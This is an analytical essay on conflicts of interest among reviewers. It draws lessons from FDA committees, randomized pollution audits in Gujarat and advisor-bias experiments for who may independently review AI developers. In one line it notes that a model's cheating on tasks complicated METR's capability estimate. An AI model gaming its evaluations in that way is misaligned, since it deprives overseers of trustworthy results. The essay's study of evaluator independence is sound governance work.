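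A data monitoring committee can accidentally reveal its concerns to a trial's sponsor by requesting data. Cytel's *Regulatory Guidance on Patient-Centric DMC Risk-Benefit Assessments* notes that many committees get data on a drug's benefits only on request. A sponsor that receives such a request can guess that the members have seen signs of harm and want to know whether the benefits outweigh it. Routinely sending committees the benefit data avoids this problem.

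### Why the sponsor can pay the committee

A trial's sponsor pays the members of its monitoring committee because it needs the committee, has the money, and would find few experts willing to work for nothing. Payment still gives members a reason to please the sponsor, particularly if they hope for a seat on its next committee. Several safeguards limit this influence. The charter fixes the main criteria before anyone sees a result, so members cannot easily shift the standard to suit the sponsor. Members also have no other income from the sponsor to protect. FDA advises that the charter include a procedure for telling the agency when a member leaves and why. Under such a procedure, a sponsor that removed a difficult member would have to explain the removal. FDA can also request the committee's minutes once the trial is over.

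Keeping the death rates from the sponsor during the trial probably helps most. A company that has not seen them does not know whether it needs a favour from the committee, cannot dispute them, and cannot adjust the trial to improve them.

Unlike trial sponsors, AI developers usually run the tests and see the results first. OpenAI chose the first transcripts that METR read in the Hugging Face investigation. A developer could let an outside evaluator design some tests and withhold the scores until a set date, but its staff would still be using the model every day. A trial sponsor can ignore its monitoring committee's advice, whereas OpenAI is not supposed to be able to ignore its board's safety committee.

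### Waivers for experts on drug advisory committees

After the trials, the FDA often asks outside experts whether it should approve a drug. It has more than 30 advisory committees, which meet in public and vote, but the FDA makes the final decision. Most members count as temporary government employees, and federal law generally bars them from matters that could affect their own finances or those of a spouse or child.

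Members of FDA advisory committees fill in a disclosure form before each meeting. If FDA's staff find a financial conflict, they can recuse the member or grant a waiver. According to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a waiver can be granted if the need for the member's expertise outweighs the potential conflict, or if the interest is too small to be likely to affect the member's service. FDA must publish the type, nature and size of the interest, and its reasons for the waiver, at least 15 days before the meeting.

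A member may also have a non-financial tie, such as a close relationship with someone at the company, that could make a reasonable person doubt their impartiality. FDA can authorise that member to take part if the government's interest in their participation outweighs the doubt. FDA officials told GAO that ethics regulations generally prohibit them from disclosing these authorisations. The public therefore learns about a member's shares but generally not about a friendship, even though friendships are judged by how they would look to the public.

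FDA uses these powers sparingly. GAO looked at 17 meetings held between 2018 and 2025 by the committees that review opioid painkillers. FDA invited an average of 29 members to each meeting. Across all 17, it recused members 15 times (about 3% of invitations), granted one waiver and authorised seven members to take part although their impartiality might be in question. Outsiders cannot judge whether 3% was too low, because FDA has not finished the guidance on financial conflicts that Congress required more than 13 years ago.

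The three kinds of panel compare as follows.

| | Independent review board | Data monitoring committee | FDA advisory committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the reviewers? | The company that runs the board; the sponsor or research institution picks the board | The sponsor or the trial's steering committee | FDA or the health secretary |
| Who pays them? | The board's owner, from review fees | The sponsor | The government |
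| Who can remove them? | The board's owner; a sponsor can take its next study elsewhere | The sponsor, which should give FDA its reasons | The health secretary or FDA's commissioner |
| What may they see? | The study plan, consent form and later reports | Interim results that the sponsor cannot see | Evidence from the company and FDA |
| Who must act on their findings? | The researchers, who cannot start without approval | Nobody; the sponsor decides | Nobody; FDA decides |
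| Who may publish? | Minutes normally stay private, though FDA can inspect them | Minutes stay confidential during the trial; FDA can request them afterwards | Meetings are public, and FDA publishes transcripts |

### How conflicted experts voted

Conflicts used to be common on these committees. Public Citizen cites a newspaper investigation that found conflicts among a third of the experts at 102 product-specific meetings between 1998 and mid-2000. Peter Lurie and colleagues at Public Citizen studied 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. They found only a weak link between some kinds of conflict and members' votes, and calculated that excluding the conflicted members would not have changed the outcomes, according to Pink Sheet. They still recommended recusal for large conflicts.

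That calculation leaves out the effect of discussion. A respected member who argues for a drug can sway colleagues who have no ties, and removing that member's vote afterwards does not undo the influence. Florida State's rule that conflicted members must leave the room addresses this better than only barring them from voting.

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) examined 1,379 committee members and found that experts with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review tended to vote in its favour. Experts with ties to several companies did not, a result that The Milbank Quarterly (2014), which published the study, called surprising. One possible reason is that an expert who also works for competitors has less to gain from any single approval. Another is that companies all seek out the leading experts, so having many clients may reflect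 an expert's standing more than loyalty to any one of them.

*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* found a consistent but weak link between conflicts and votes for approval when it used FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. With a broader definition, conflicted members were less likely to vote for approval. Members' expertise and other characteristics explained their votes better than conflicts did. None of these studies can show whether payments change votes, because a company may hire an expert who already thinks well of its drug.

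According to *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, an earlier version of the same paper, average expertise on the committees dropped sharply after Congress in effect shut out members with financial conflicts. The conflict rules proposed for AI panels involve the same trade-off between independence and expertise, with a smaller pool of experts. The voting studies suggest first excluding people whose only ties are to the company under review, because their votes showed the clearest bias.

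In April 2025 Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, announced that the agency would stop employees of the companies it regulates from serving as official committee members where the law allowed. These industry representatives had never had a vote. Genevieve Kanter, who wrote the 2014 study, said in BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won't 'Move the Needle Much'* that the scientific members' ties were the harder problem. According to RAPS, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., also dismissed and replaced members of several vaccine committees, citing past relationships with drug companies. In July 2026 BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA's credibility* reported that seven members of the panel on compounded drugs, which pharmacies mix to order, had ties to businesses that deal in peptides, one of the subjects the panel was due to consider. A rule written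 to exclude people with ties to large drug companies could miss these members, though they may have just as much to gain from the panel's advice.

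## Experiments on auditors paid by the firm they check

The studies of FDA committees could not separate the effect of a payment from the company's choice of whom to pay. Experiments can do this by randomly assigning who works for whom. Economists have tried this with real pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, and psychologists have tried it in smaller experiments with accountants and volunteers.

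### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court began requiring the state's more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own audit firm. The auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sent their readings to the factory and the state regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the audits unreliable. They did so even though no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but proper sampling at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so some auditors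 were probably inventing readings.

With the regulator's help, the economists tried out a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions around the state's two largest cities, and chance decided which 233 of them came under the new rules. The other 240 went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new rules changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
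- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within two weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, so the average stayed the same.

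Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules, which the plants' auditors did not expect. Those auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in chimney gases. The back-checks found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to attract attention.

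The new rules greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it. The table gives the average gap in standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary, so that pollutants with different units can be combined.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checks in the same range | 19% | 14% |
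| Readings for all pollutants that auditors wrongly put within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Average gap between auditors' readings and back-checks | 0.30 standard deviations too low | about 0.09 too low |

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, so better auditors signing up for the new scheme cannot explain the improvement. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when the researchers had assigned it than when the plant had hired it. The gap between these firms' readings and the back-checks also shrank by about half under the new scheme, but chance could explain a change of that size.

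About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the other group account for part of the difference, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Those plants risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported accurately. When the regulator acted against plants at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off their utilities over 70% of the time, compared with under 10% for plants less than one and a half times over it.

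### What the Gujarat design cannot separate

Every plant in the treatment group received the whole package because the sample was too small to test each change separately, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution in the treatment group jumped just when the accuracy bonuses began, which is some evidence that the bonuses had an effect, but something else may have changed at the same time. Back-checks may also have had their own effect. Audit firms that had recently been back-checked reported more accurately at plants under the old rules, though not at plants under the new ones.

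Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and also take a bribe from the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test whether random assignment would have helped at the old price and without checks. It also lasted only two years, and the economists warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

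Back-checks suit pollution because it is a physical quantity with a legal limit and a standard way to measure it, so a second engineer can sample the same chimney ten days later. Much AI evaluation is less settled. METR's estimate of the longest task that GPT-5.6 Sol could finish depended heavily on how METR counted the model's cheating. Another evaluator could repeat every run and would still have to decide how to count it. If the two disagreed, neither would necessarily be lenient, and a bonus for agreement would mostly reward them for adopting the same conventions. There is also no measurement to check a judgement that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

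Some parts of an AI review resemble a chimney reading. A checker can establish whether the developer ran the tests it promised, whether the logs support the scores, and whether a filter still stops an attack it stopped last month. But even accurate results may not change a developer's behaviour if the developer has no reason to fear a penalty.

### Taking the client's side

Many false readings in Gujarat were probably deliberate, since an auditor who skipped a measurement would know it. But reviewers can also favour a client without meaning to. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 professional auditors five cases in which accounting rules had no clear answer. They told half the auditors that the company under review had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Auditors who were told they worked for the company approved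 its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others.

The gap is modest and the cases were hypothetical, but these auditors had unusual reasons to be strict. They had all recently moved from Arthur Andersen, several worried that its collapse reflected badly on them, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

Half of the participants made their own valuation before judging the company's, and this made no significant difference. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case similarly recommended that reviewers list possible harms before reading the developer's list. Doing so may help reviewers notice more dangers but may not counteract the effect of knowing who hired them.

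Moore and colleagues then ran a role-play with 112 volunteers in groups of four. A buyer and a seller negotiated over a fictional company, and each had an agent. After advising their clients, the agents wrote a private valuation that only the experimenters would see. Agents earned an extra $3 if their valuation came within $3 million of the $14 million set by a panel of professors. The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million, although both had read the same information.

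The agents knew that their role had influenced them but underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought it had raised their valuation by about $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. Together, these effects would explain only about $1 million of the nearly $8 million gap between their valuations.

The type of pay made no significant difference to these private valuations. Some agents received a fixed $9, some shared in their client's result, and some hoped for future business from the client. In a third experiment, with another 112 people, every agent received the fixed fee. The sellers' agents still gave a higher private figure than the buyers' agents, $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Of all the agents, 57% bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were.

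The evidence that taking sides causes bias is stronger than the evidence that pay does not matter. The second experiment had only 56 agents across three kinds of pay, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The volunteers were not professionals and faced no penalty for a bad valuation. Some may have wanted their private figure to agree with what they had told their client. The volunteers started out as advocates, whereas an auditor is supposed to start out neutral. In AI, they most resemble a reviewer who also advises the developer, or a safety employee who has spent months helping to prepare the model for release.

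Auditors in Gujarat did respond to a package that included different pay, possibly because the scheme also changed whom they worked for. A randomly assigned auditor had no reason to think of the plant as a client, while an agent on a fixed fee still had a buyer or seller to help.

### Disclosure that makes advice worse

Disclosing a conflict of interest is easy, and evaluators such as Epoch AI and METR already rely on it. But Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can hurt the people it is meant to protect.

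Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment, in which 147 students acted as either estimators or advisers. Estimators guessed the value of the coins in six jars after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers could examine the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and suggested a value to an estimator. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. The researchers disclosed this conflict to one group of estimators and hid it from another.

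| | Adviser paid for accurate guesses | Adviser paid for high guesses, conflict hidden | Adviser paid for high guesses, conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice (true average: $18.16) | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average error against true value | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Average error against honest advisers' own estimates | $3.41 | $4.52 | $6.20 |

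Advisers suggested values $3.32 higher than they privately believed the coins were worth when the conflict was hidden, and $7.10 higher when it was disclosed. Estimators who knew of the conflict trusted the advice less, but not by enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerate more to offset the distrust they expect, and that they feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further experiments on both explanations.

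Students in the coin task tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes moved them closer to the truth. The researchers therefore also measured errors against what honest advisers thought the jars were worth. Cain's second experiment used real houses, which people valued more accurately, and kept each adviser with the same estimator for four rounds. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advice averaged about $204,000 when both sides wanted accuracy, $236,000 when the adviser had a hidden conflict and $255,000 when the adviser had to disclose it.

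Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, repeated the coin task online and got very similar results. Average errors, measured against honest advisers' estimates, were $3.56 with unbiased advice, $4.85 with a hidden conflict and $6.49 with a disclosed one. Robertson used the average advice from the 2005 experiment instead of live advisers, so the study replicated the finding that people correct too little for a conflict but could not test whether disclosure makes advisers exaggerate.

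Other experiments have found that disclosure improved advice when advisers could build a reputation, when the people they advised could punish them, or when professional norms told them to put clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to identify. In some, advisers gave a figure outside the range they knew contained the true value. Cain has an interest in defending the original result, but the objection applies well to AI evaluation, where readers can rarely tell a biased estimate from an honest one.

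Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make matters worse even when advisers have a reputation to protect, though disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition is less reassuring in AI, because evaluators usually compete for developers' cooperation rather than for the trust of the people who read their reports.

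### Fees, assignment, checks and disclosure in AI reviews

A fixed fee stops a developer from paying more for a good result, but it does little about an evaluator who hopes for another contract or has come to see the developer as a client to help. Apollo Research already refuses fees that depend on its findings, so a fixed fee would change little there. Removing advisory work from the reviewer's job would probably do more.

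Random assignment addresses the problem more directly, because a developer cannot shop for a lenient reviewer and a reviewer gains nothing from a reputation for leniency. It would be harder to arrange in AI than in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year and more volunteers than the scheme needed, because few organisations can evaluate an advanced model. Developers would also want to reject evaluators they did not trust with secrets, and each rejection would give them back some choice of reviewer. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's business, as AI evaluators do. Some proposals for AI would also replace payment by the developer with pooled or insurer funding.

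Random back-checks work only if there are enough items to sample. If each reading has a 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who invents ten readings has about an 11% chance of avoiding every check. At the same rate, an AI evaluator who writes two lenient reports a year would avoid every check 64% of the time. A checker should therefore sample test runs and transcripts within each review instead of sampling whole reviews. METR did something similar at OpenAI when it traced a random sample of the agents' messages.

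Disclosing a conflict of interest helps most when the people who learn of it can do more than adjust their trust in the reviewer. Robertson found that disclosure improved people's estimates when unbiased advisers were also available, and that having an unbiased adviser mattered most. Even if readers had known from the start that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, they would probably have discounted the o3 score by the wrong amount. A regulator that learns of such a tie would do better to have someone else repeat the test.

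## Whom the proposed rules for AI reviewers would exclude

Random assignment and repeat tests both depend on a list of people fit to review. Since 2025, researchers, evaluators and two American states have written rules on who may review an AI developer. Most concern money and past jobs, and they set different limits on both. None of the rules explicitly excludes a marketing head or a chief executive.

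### The proposals side by side

Brundage and colleagues write that individual auditors "should have no direct financial stake in the companies they assess". A footnote limits the strict rule to the lead auditor, who is responsible for the whole audit. Other team members may own shares if they disclose them. Brundage and colleagues also say that audit firms should keep auditing separate from other work such as consulting.

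The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, has a standard for evaluations called AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the first for the most advanced AI. Under AEF-1, an evaluator's pay must not depend on its findings, and the evaluator must be free to choose its methods and measures of success. It must also disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Evaluators adopt the standard voluntarily. SecureBio, which tested GPT-5.6 Sol for biological risks before release, follows principles that build on AEF-1.

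The EU's Code of Practice requires developers that sign it to ensure that qualified independent evaluators get adequate access, information and time, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Evaluators need all three to do the job well, but these requirements do not determine who counts as independent.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes stricter rules for reviewers. NeurIPS is one of the main machine learning conferences, and some papers on AI safety claim that a model is safe enough while withholding the tests behind the claim. Authors whose test material was too dangerous to publish would show it to a confidential panel of five to seven people with three-year terms. The panel would publish a short statement on how well the evidence supported the claim, but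 would have no say over whether a company may release the model. The conference would decide who handled each paper, so authors could not choose a lenient reviewer.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, covers models that a company uses internally, perhaps long before any release. It proposes a board that would read test results from a team of employees, then decide whether staff may use a new model and for what. The board's members would be either independent experts appointed by the company or government officials. Stix and colleagues prefer outsiders to employees because outsiders would be "less conflicted".

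Two states have turned conflict rules into law. Illinois's governor signed its act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It is the first state law to require independent audits of large AI developers. California's governor signed AB 1405 on 9 September. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's controls for compliance with Californian law must join a state register and follow the register's conflict rules, and the state can remove auditors who break them.

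| | Shares in the developer | Former employees | Fees and grants | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Lead auditor may hold none directly; others disclose | Cooling-off period of unstated length | No "material revenue dependence on any single client" | Proposal, January 2026 |
| AEF-1 | Disclose conflicts | Disclose conflicts | Pay must not depend on findings; disclose financial dependence | Voluntary standard |
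| EU Code of Practice | No stated limit | No stated limit | No stated limit | Voluntary code |
| NeurIPS panel | Recusal for "equity holdings exceeding standard index exposure" | Out for 24 months, if a salary counts as funding | Academics: none from a leading developer for 24 months. Evaluators: less than a majority from any one developer | Proposal, May 2026 |
| Apollo's board | No stated limit | No stated limit | No stated limit | Proposal, 2025 |
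| Illinois | Neither side may have a "financial interest in the other party" | No stated limit | No stated limit | Law; audits from January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Barred if the interest "would reasonably be expected to impair" independence | Out for 12 months if they had a material part in the subject of the audit | Reasonable pay for the audit is not in itself a conflict | Law; registration from January 2029 |

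The Illinois wording comes from Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, and the California wording from CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

### Thresholds that are missing or odd

Brundage and colleagues do not say what percentage of an auditor's revenue would count as material. They think the limit may have to be higher than the 10% or 15% of fees common for financial auditors, because so few companies build the most advanced AI. An auditor whose only clients are five developers paying equal fees earns 20% from each, and would need seven to get below 15%. It could also find clients elsewhere or sell other services, but selling those services to developers would bring back the conflict that separating auditing from consulting is meant to prevent.

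The NeurIPS thresholds are inconsistent. An academic who took a small grant from one developer last year could not join the panel, while an evaluator that got 40% of its income from one developer and 40% from another could send a member. Panel members must also recuse themselves from a paper if they have written with any of its authors in the past five years, or if the organisation behind it has funded them in the past 24 months. A member could therefore vote on a company's paper 25 months after its last payment to them, but not on a paper by someone they wrote with four years ago, even though money is usually the larger threat to impartiality.

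Recusal would also be hard to carry out. The panel would receive the evidence without the authors' names, to keep reviewing anonymous, so members could not tell whether they had a tie to declare. The institution holding the files would know the names and could check for ties, but Vishwarupe and colleagues do not assign it that task.

California's rules became weaker as the bill moved through the legislature. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) describes a version that barred auditors from auditing any company that had employed them in the past 12 months, and from taking a job there for 12 months after an audit. The final law limits the first ban to people who had worked on the subject of the audit. It bans auditors from seeking or accepting a job only while the audit is under way, so they could accept an offer as soon as it ends. The 2025 version had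 to override a California law that protects people's freedom to change jobs, which may be why legislators dropped the longer ban.

The final act bars registered auditors from evaluating any system or process that they materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client. Licensed accountants may follow their own profession's independence standards instead.

A companion law, SB 813, leaves more undecided. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to act on how it will select and regulate "independent verification organizations", private bodies with expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency would have to consider whether applicants could identify and manage conflicts of interest. BSA, a trade group for software companies, complained in August that this and the other criteria left too much unsettled, and that the bill contained few objective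 minimum qualifications.

Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year but has a brief rule on conflicts of interest, while California has detailed conflict rules but does not require an annual audit.

### Investors

The rules are stricter about shares than about any other tie. Brundage's group, the NeurIPS proposal and both state laws would keep a large direct shareholder from leading or voting in a review, because a stake that large can matter more to a reviewer than their salary.

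Investors have some claim to serve as reviewers, but they can get accurate information by reading an audit, so they do not need to help write it. Brundage and colleagues list them among the people who need reliable information about AI safety, and someone with $10 million in a developer may care more about thorough testing than a salaried academic does. The same person can also want an accurate report for private use and a reassuring one for everyone else, because a bad published finding lowers the price of their stake before they can sell.

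A ban on holding shares also excludes people who are not investors in the usual sense. Employees of private developers often receive stock that they cannot sell quickly after they leave, so Brundage and colleagues would let them assist in an audit but not lead it.

Index funds raise a smaller difficulty. Suppose a reviewer has $200,000 in a fund that has 3% of its money in the developer. Their interest is worth $6,000, and a 10% fall in the developer's shares would cost them $600. Exempting such holdings is sensible, since the rules would otherwise bar almost anyone with a pension. But a reviewer with $2 million in Microsoft, which owns a large part of OpenAI, also has only an indirect holding in OpenAI. Under the audit proposal, a lead auditor would have to disclose that holding but could keep it. The NeurIPS test is better here because it depends on whether a holding exceeds what an ordinary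 index fund would contain.

Most of the rules cover only the company under review, so a reviewer may own shares in a rival developer. Apollo Research's recusal rule has the same gap. The NeurIPS clause on equity does not specify whose shares, so the conference could read it to include a rival's. FDA's draft guidance for drug trials already covers direct competitors, and AI rules could copy its wording.

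### Marketing and sales staff

No AI proposal lists marketing or sales staff among the people to keep off a safety panel. Stix and colleagues come closest when they give product and sales as examples of teams that might have limited or no access to a powerful internal model, but they are discussing who may use the model rather than who may judge its safety.

The omission does no harm in an outside audit, because the audit proposal and both state laws require the auditor to be independent of the company. It matters for panels inside a developer, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, because none of these rules governs those panels. A sales manager on such a panel may have promised customers a launch date, and may lose a bonus if the launch slips. American rules already bar people who help set credit ratings from sales work for the same reason.

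Sales staff know things that testers have to guess. They may have heard, for example, that hospitals want a filter switched off because it blocks ordinary medical questions, which means customers will not keep the safeguard on. A panel can hear this from the sales manager, then ask the manager to leave before it discusses the evidence.

A rule that names departments would be easy to evade, since a company could give the same person a new title. A rule about pay would be harder to evade, because it would exclude anyone, even a safety manager, whose bonus or targets depend on revenue or a release date.

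Sales staff kept off the panel could still lobby its members, as Standard & Poor's commercial staff lobbied its analysts in 2017. For audits, Brundage and colleagues recommend that the company comment on draft findings at set points, and that the auditor document the comments and, where appropriate, put them in the final record. It would also help if a developer made its own sales staff follow this procedure.

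### Executives

No AI proposal lists chief executives among its exclusions either. They fall under the rules on employees, and the only rule that singles out executives concerns their money. AVERI, the auditing institute that Miles Brundage leads, refuses cash from leading AI companies and from their executives, according to MINT Research. If the rule did not cover executives, a chief executive could make a personal donation when the company could not. Asked whether Google DeepMind had paid for AVERI's audit, Brundage replied that AVERI took no compensation for the work.

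The argument for letting an executive sit on an internal panel is that the chief executive has to carry out the panel's decision and will take the blame if it goes wrong. A panel that never hears how a delay would affect the company may demand something impractical, and management may then ignore it. Sam Altman could order changes at OpenAI, and while he sat on its safety committee he at least heard the reasons for them.

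A company can keep that benefit without giving the executive a vote on the evidence. The panel would state how dangerous the model is and what would reduce the danger. The executive would then decide whether to launch, much as a drug company decides how to proceed after hearing from its trial's monitoring committee, and would record the reasons for any departure from the panel's advice. Because the final choice stays with someone who wants the launch, this works only if the board or a regulator reads the record.

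Stix and colleagues avoid that weakness by letting their board make the decision. Their board is open to a different kind of pressure, though, because the company would appoint the outside experts. A chief executive who is barred from the board but can choose its members would keep much of their influence over it. Stix and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an external board can fail if others can disband or overrule it, and cite OpenAI's previous board as an example.

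### A worked example: seven candidates for one review

Suppose a developer needs a safety review of a new model and seven people offer to serve. Suppose also that each set of rules governs the review in turn.

The investor owns $500,000 of the developer's shares. The marketing head, the chief executive and the safety researcher all work for the developer. The researcher also has stock that will vest only if they stay. The former employee built some of the model's safeguards, left six months ago and kept no shares. The academic received a $100,000 grant from the developer last year. The evaluator runs a firm that earns 20% of its revenue from testing the developer's models.

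| Candidate | Brundage and colleagues | NeurIPS panel | California AB 1405 | Illinois | Apollo's board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | May assist after disclosure, but not lead | No vote | Almost certainly barred | Barred | Not addressed |
| Marketing head | Barred | No vote | Barred | Barred | No seat |
| Chief executive | Barred | No vote | Barred | Barred | No seat, but may help to choose members |
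| Safety researcher with unvested stock | Barred | No vote; might advise | Barred | Barred | No seat, but may help to write the report the board reads |
| Employee who left six months ago | Narrow subcontract | No vote for another 18 months | Barred for another six months | Probably allowed | Not addressed |
| Academic with a company grant | Probably allowed after disclosure | No vote until 24 months after the funding ends | Depends on whether the grant would impair independence | Depends on whether a grant is a financial interest | Not addressed |
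| Evaluator earning 20% from the developer | Unclear | A seat, but recusal from this review | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Not addressed |

All five sets of rules bar the three current employees from voting or signing. Of the three, the safety researcher would be the greatest loss, because they may understand the model better than anyone else on the list. They are also the most exposed to pressure, since losing the job would mean losing their unvested stock. If they resigned to join the review, that stock would normally lapse, but the rules on former employees would then apply to them.

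The proposals differ most clearly in how they treat former employees. California's law would make an engineer who built the safeguards under review wait before auditing them. Someone who had spent the same years selling the developer's products could audit them at once, unless the law's general clause on relationships excluded them. This makes sense as a rule against self-review, but it does less to address loyalty to old colleagues or hopes of returning to the company. Illinois's clause covers only financial interests, so it would not exclude an engineer who had sold their shares.

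The academic with a grant does worst under the NeurIPS rules and fairly well under the audit proposal. A grant pays for students and equipment, not the professor's personal expenses, but losing it may hurt a professor whose laboratory depends on it more than a fall in a share price hurts a wealthy investor. None of the proposals uses the size of the grant relative to the laboratory's budget, which would be a better test than whether a grant exists.

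California's rules are the most lenient toward evaluators. They don't treat reasonable pay for an audit as a conflict in itself, so a firm that earned 90% of its income from the developer's audits could argue that it was as independent as one that earned 20%. The state agency may add stricter standards. To keep the contract, the firm that earned 20% would have to raise its total revenue by a third under a 15% limit and double it under a 10% limit.

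### Too few experts

Every exclusion reduces an already small pool of reviewers. According to an August 2025 analysis by the California Legislature, the state's Chamber of Commerce and others called AB 1405 premature because it would impose mandatory audits before there were comprehensive standards or enough qualified auditors. The claim about mandatory audits was an exaggeration, since the bill as introduced required no audits, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. But BSA had also warned that the field lacked standards, rules of professional conduct and resources.

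The committee replied that demand for audits would increase the number of auditors. New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of software used in hiring, and firms such as Holistic AI, Rocket-Hire and Babl now do AI audits. This is some evidence that the supply can grow, but checking a hiring tool for bias takes different skills from finding out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Many people who can do the latter learned how at the companies under review.

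Waiting periods also make the people they apply to less useful as reviewers. If a major model comes out about every 110 days, a former employee barred for 12 months misses three releases, and one barred for 24 months misses six. By then they may have no conflicts, but their knowledge may be out of date.

The more reviews there are to staff, the fewer experts a rule can exclude. The NeurIPS panel would handle at most five papers a year during its trial. Each paper would take 40 to 60 hours of work in total, so five to seven people could manage with roughly 30 to 60 hours each. A conference can probably find seven people without ties. Annual audits of every large developer would need many more, all at the same time.

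The EU Code lets a developer go ahead without a qualified outside evaluator if it searched early and failed to find one, though it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it judges the risk. A company in a hurry has little reason to search hard. The other proposals would make limited use of people with conflicts, in four ways.

**Disclosure** excludes no experts and is the easiest answer to adopt. *Audit Cards* (2025), a template for audit reports, has auditors report how they were selected and paid and what conflicts they have. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) suggests something similar. People correct badly for disclosed conflicts, so these statements are most useful to someone who can replace the reviewer or order a second test. Brundage and colleagues propose a public register of auditors' interests, which would help a regulator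 replace a conflicted auditor before the audit starts.

Recusal works well when a panel reviews many companies, because members' ties differ and only one or two have to sit out each case. It is of little use in an audit of a single company, where a conflicted auditor has nothing else to review. Even on the NeurIPS panel, it could exclude a large part of the field. The auditing paper by Brundage et al. has 48 authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research, Epoch AI and several universities. If one of them submitted a paper to NeurIPS, the five-year rule would bar the other 47 from voting on it. The protocol also sets no minimum number of voters, so if three members of a five-person panel recused themselves, the other two might decide the case.

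**Non-voting advisers** let a panel use industry knowledge without giving industry a vote. Vishwarupe and colleagues would let industry researchers advise on a paper when no voting member has the expertise, and the panel would record their input in its public statement. But if the adviser is the only person who understands the subject, the others will probably vote as the adviser suggests. Asking two advisers from competing companies would help, because their interests would differ and the panel could see where they disagreed.

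Narrow subcontracts suit former employees best. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, Brundage and colleagues would let a recent employee work on a larger audit with "a very specific technical remit", under a lead auditor without the same ties. For example, a former employee who had built the developer's safeguards could explain how it stores its logs while someone else tested the safeguards. Any such exception should come with a public justification.

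A lead auditor might be a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. Brundage and his co-authors reply that this can happen under any conflict rules, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing. Signing gives the lead auditor a reason to check the work, but it doesn't give them the expertise to do so. If only the former employee can tell whether a test was fair, the audit needs a second specialist, perhaps one who left a different developer.

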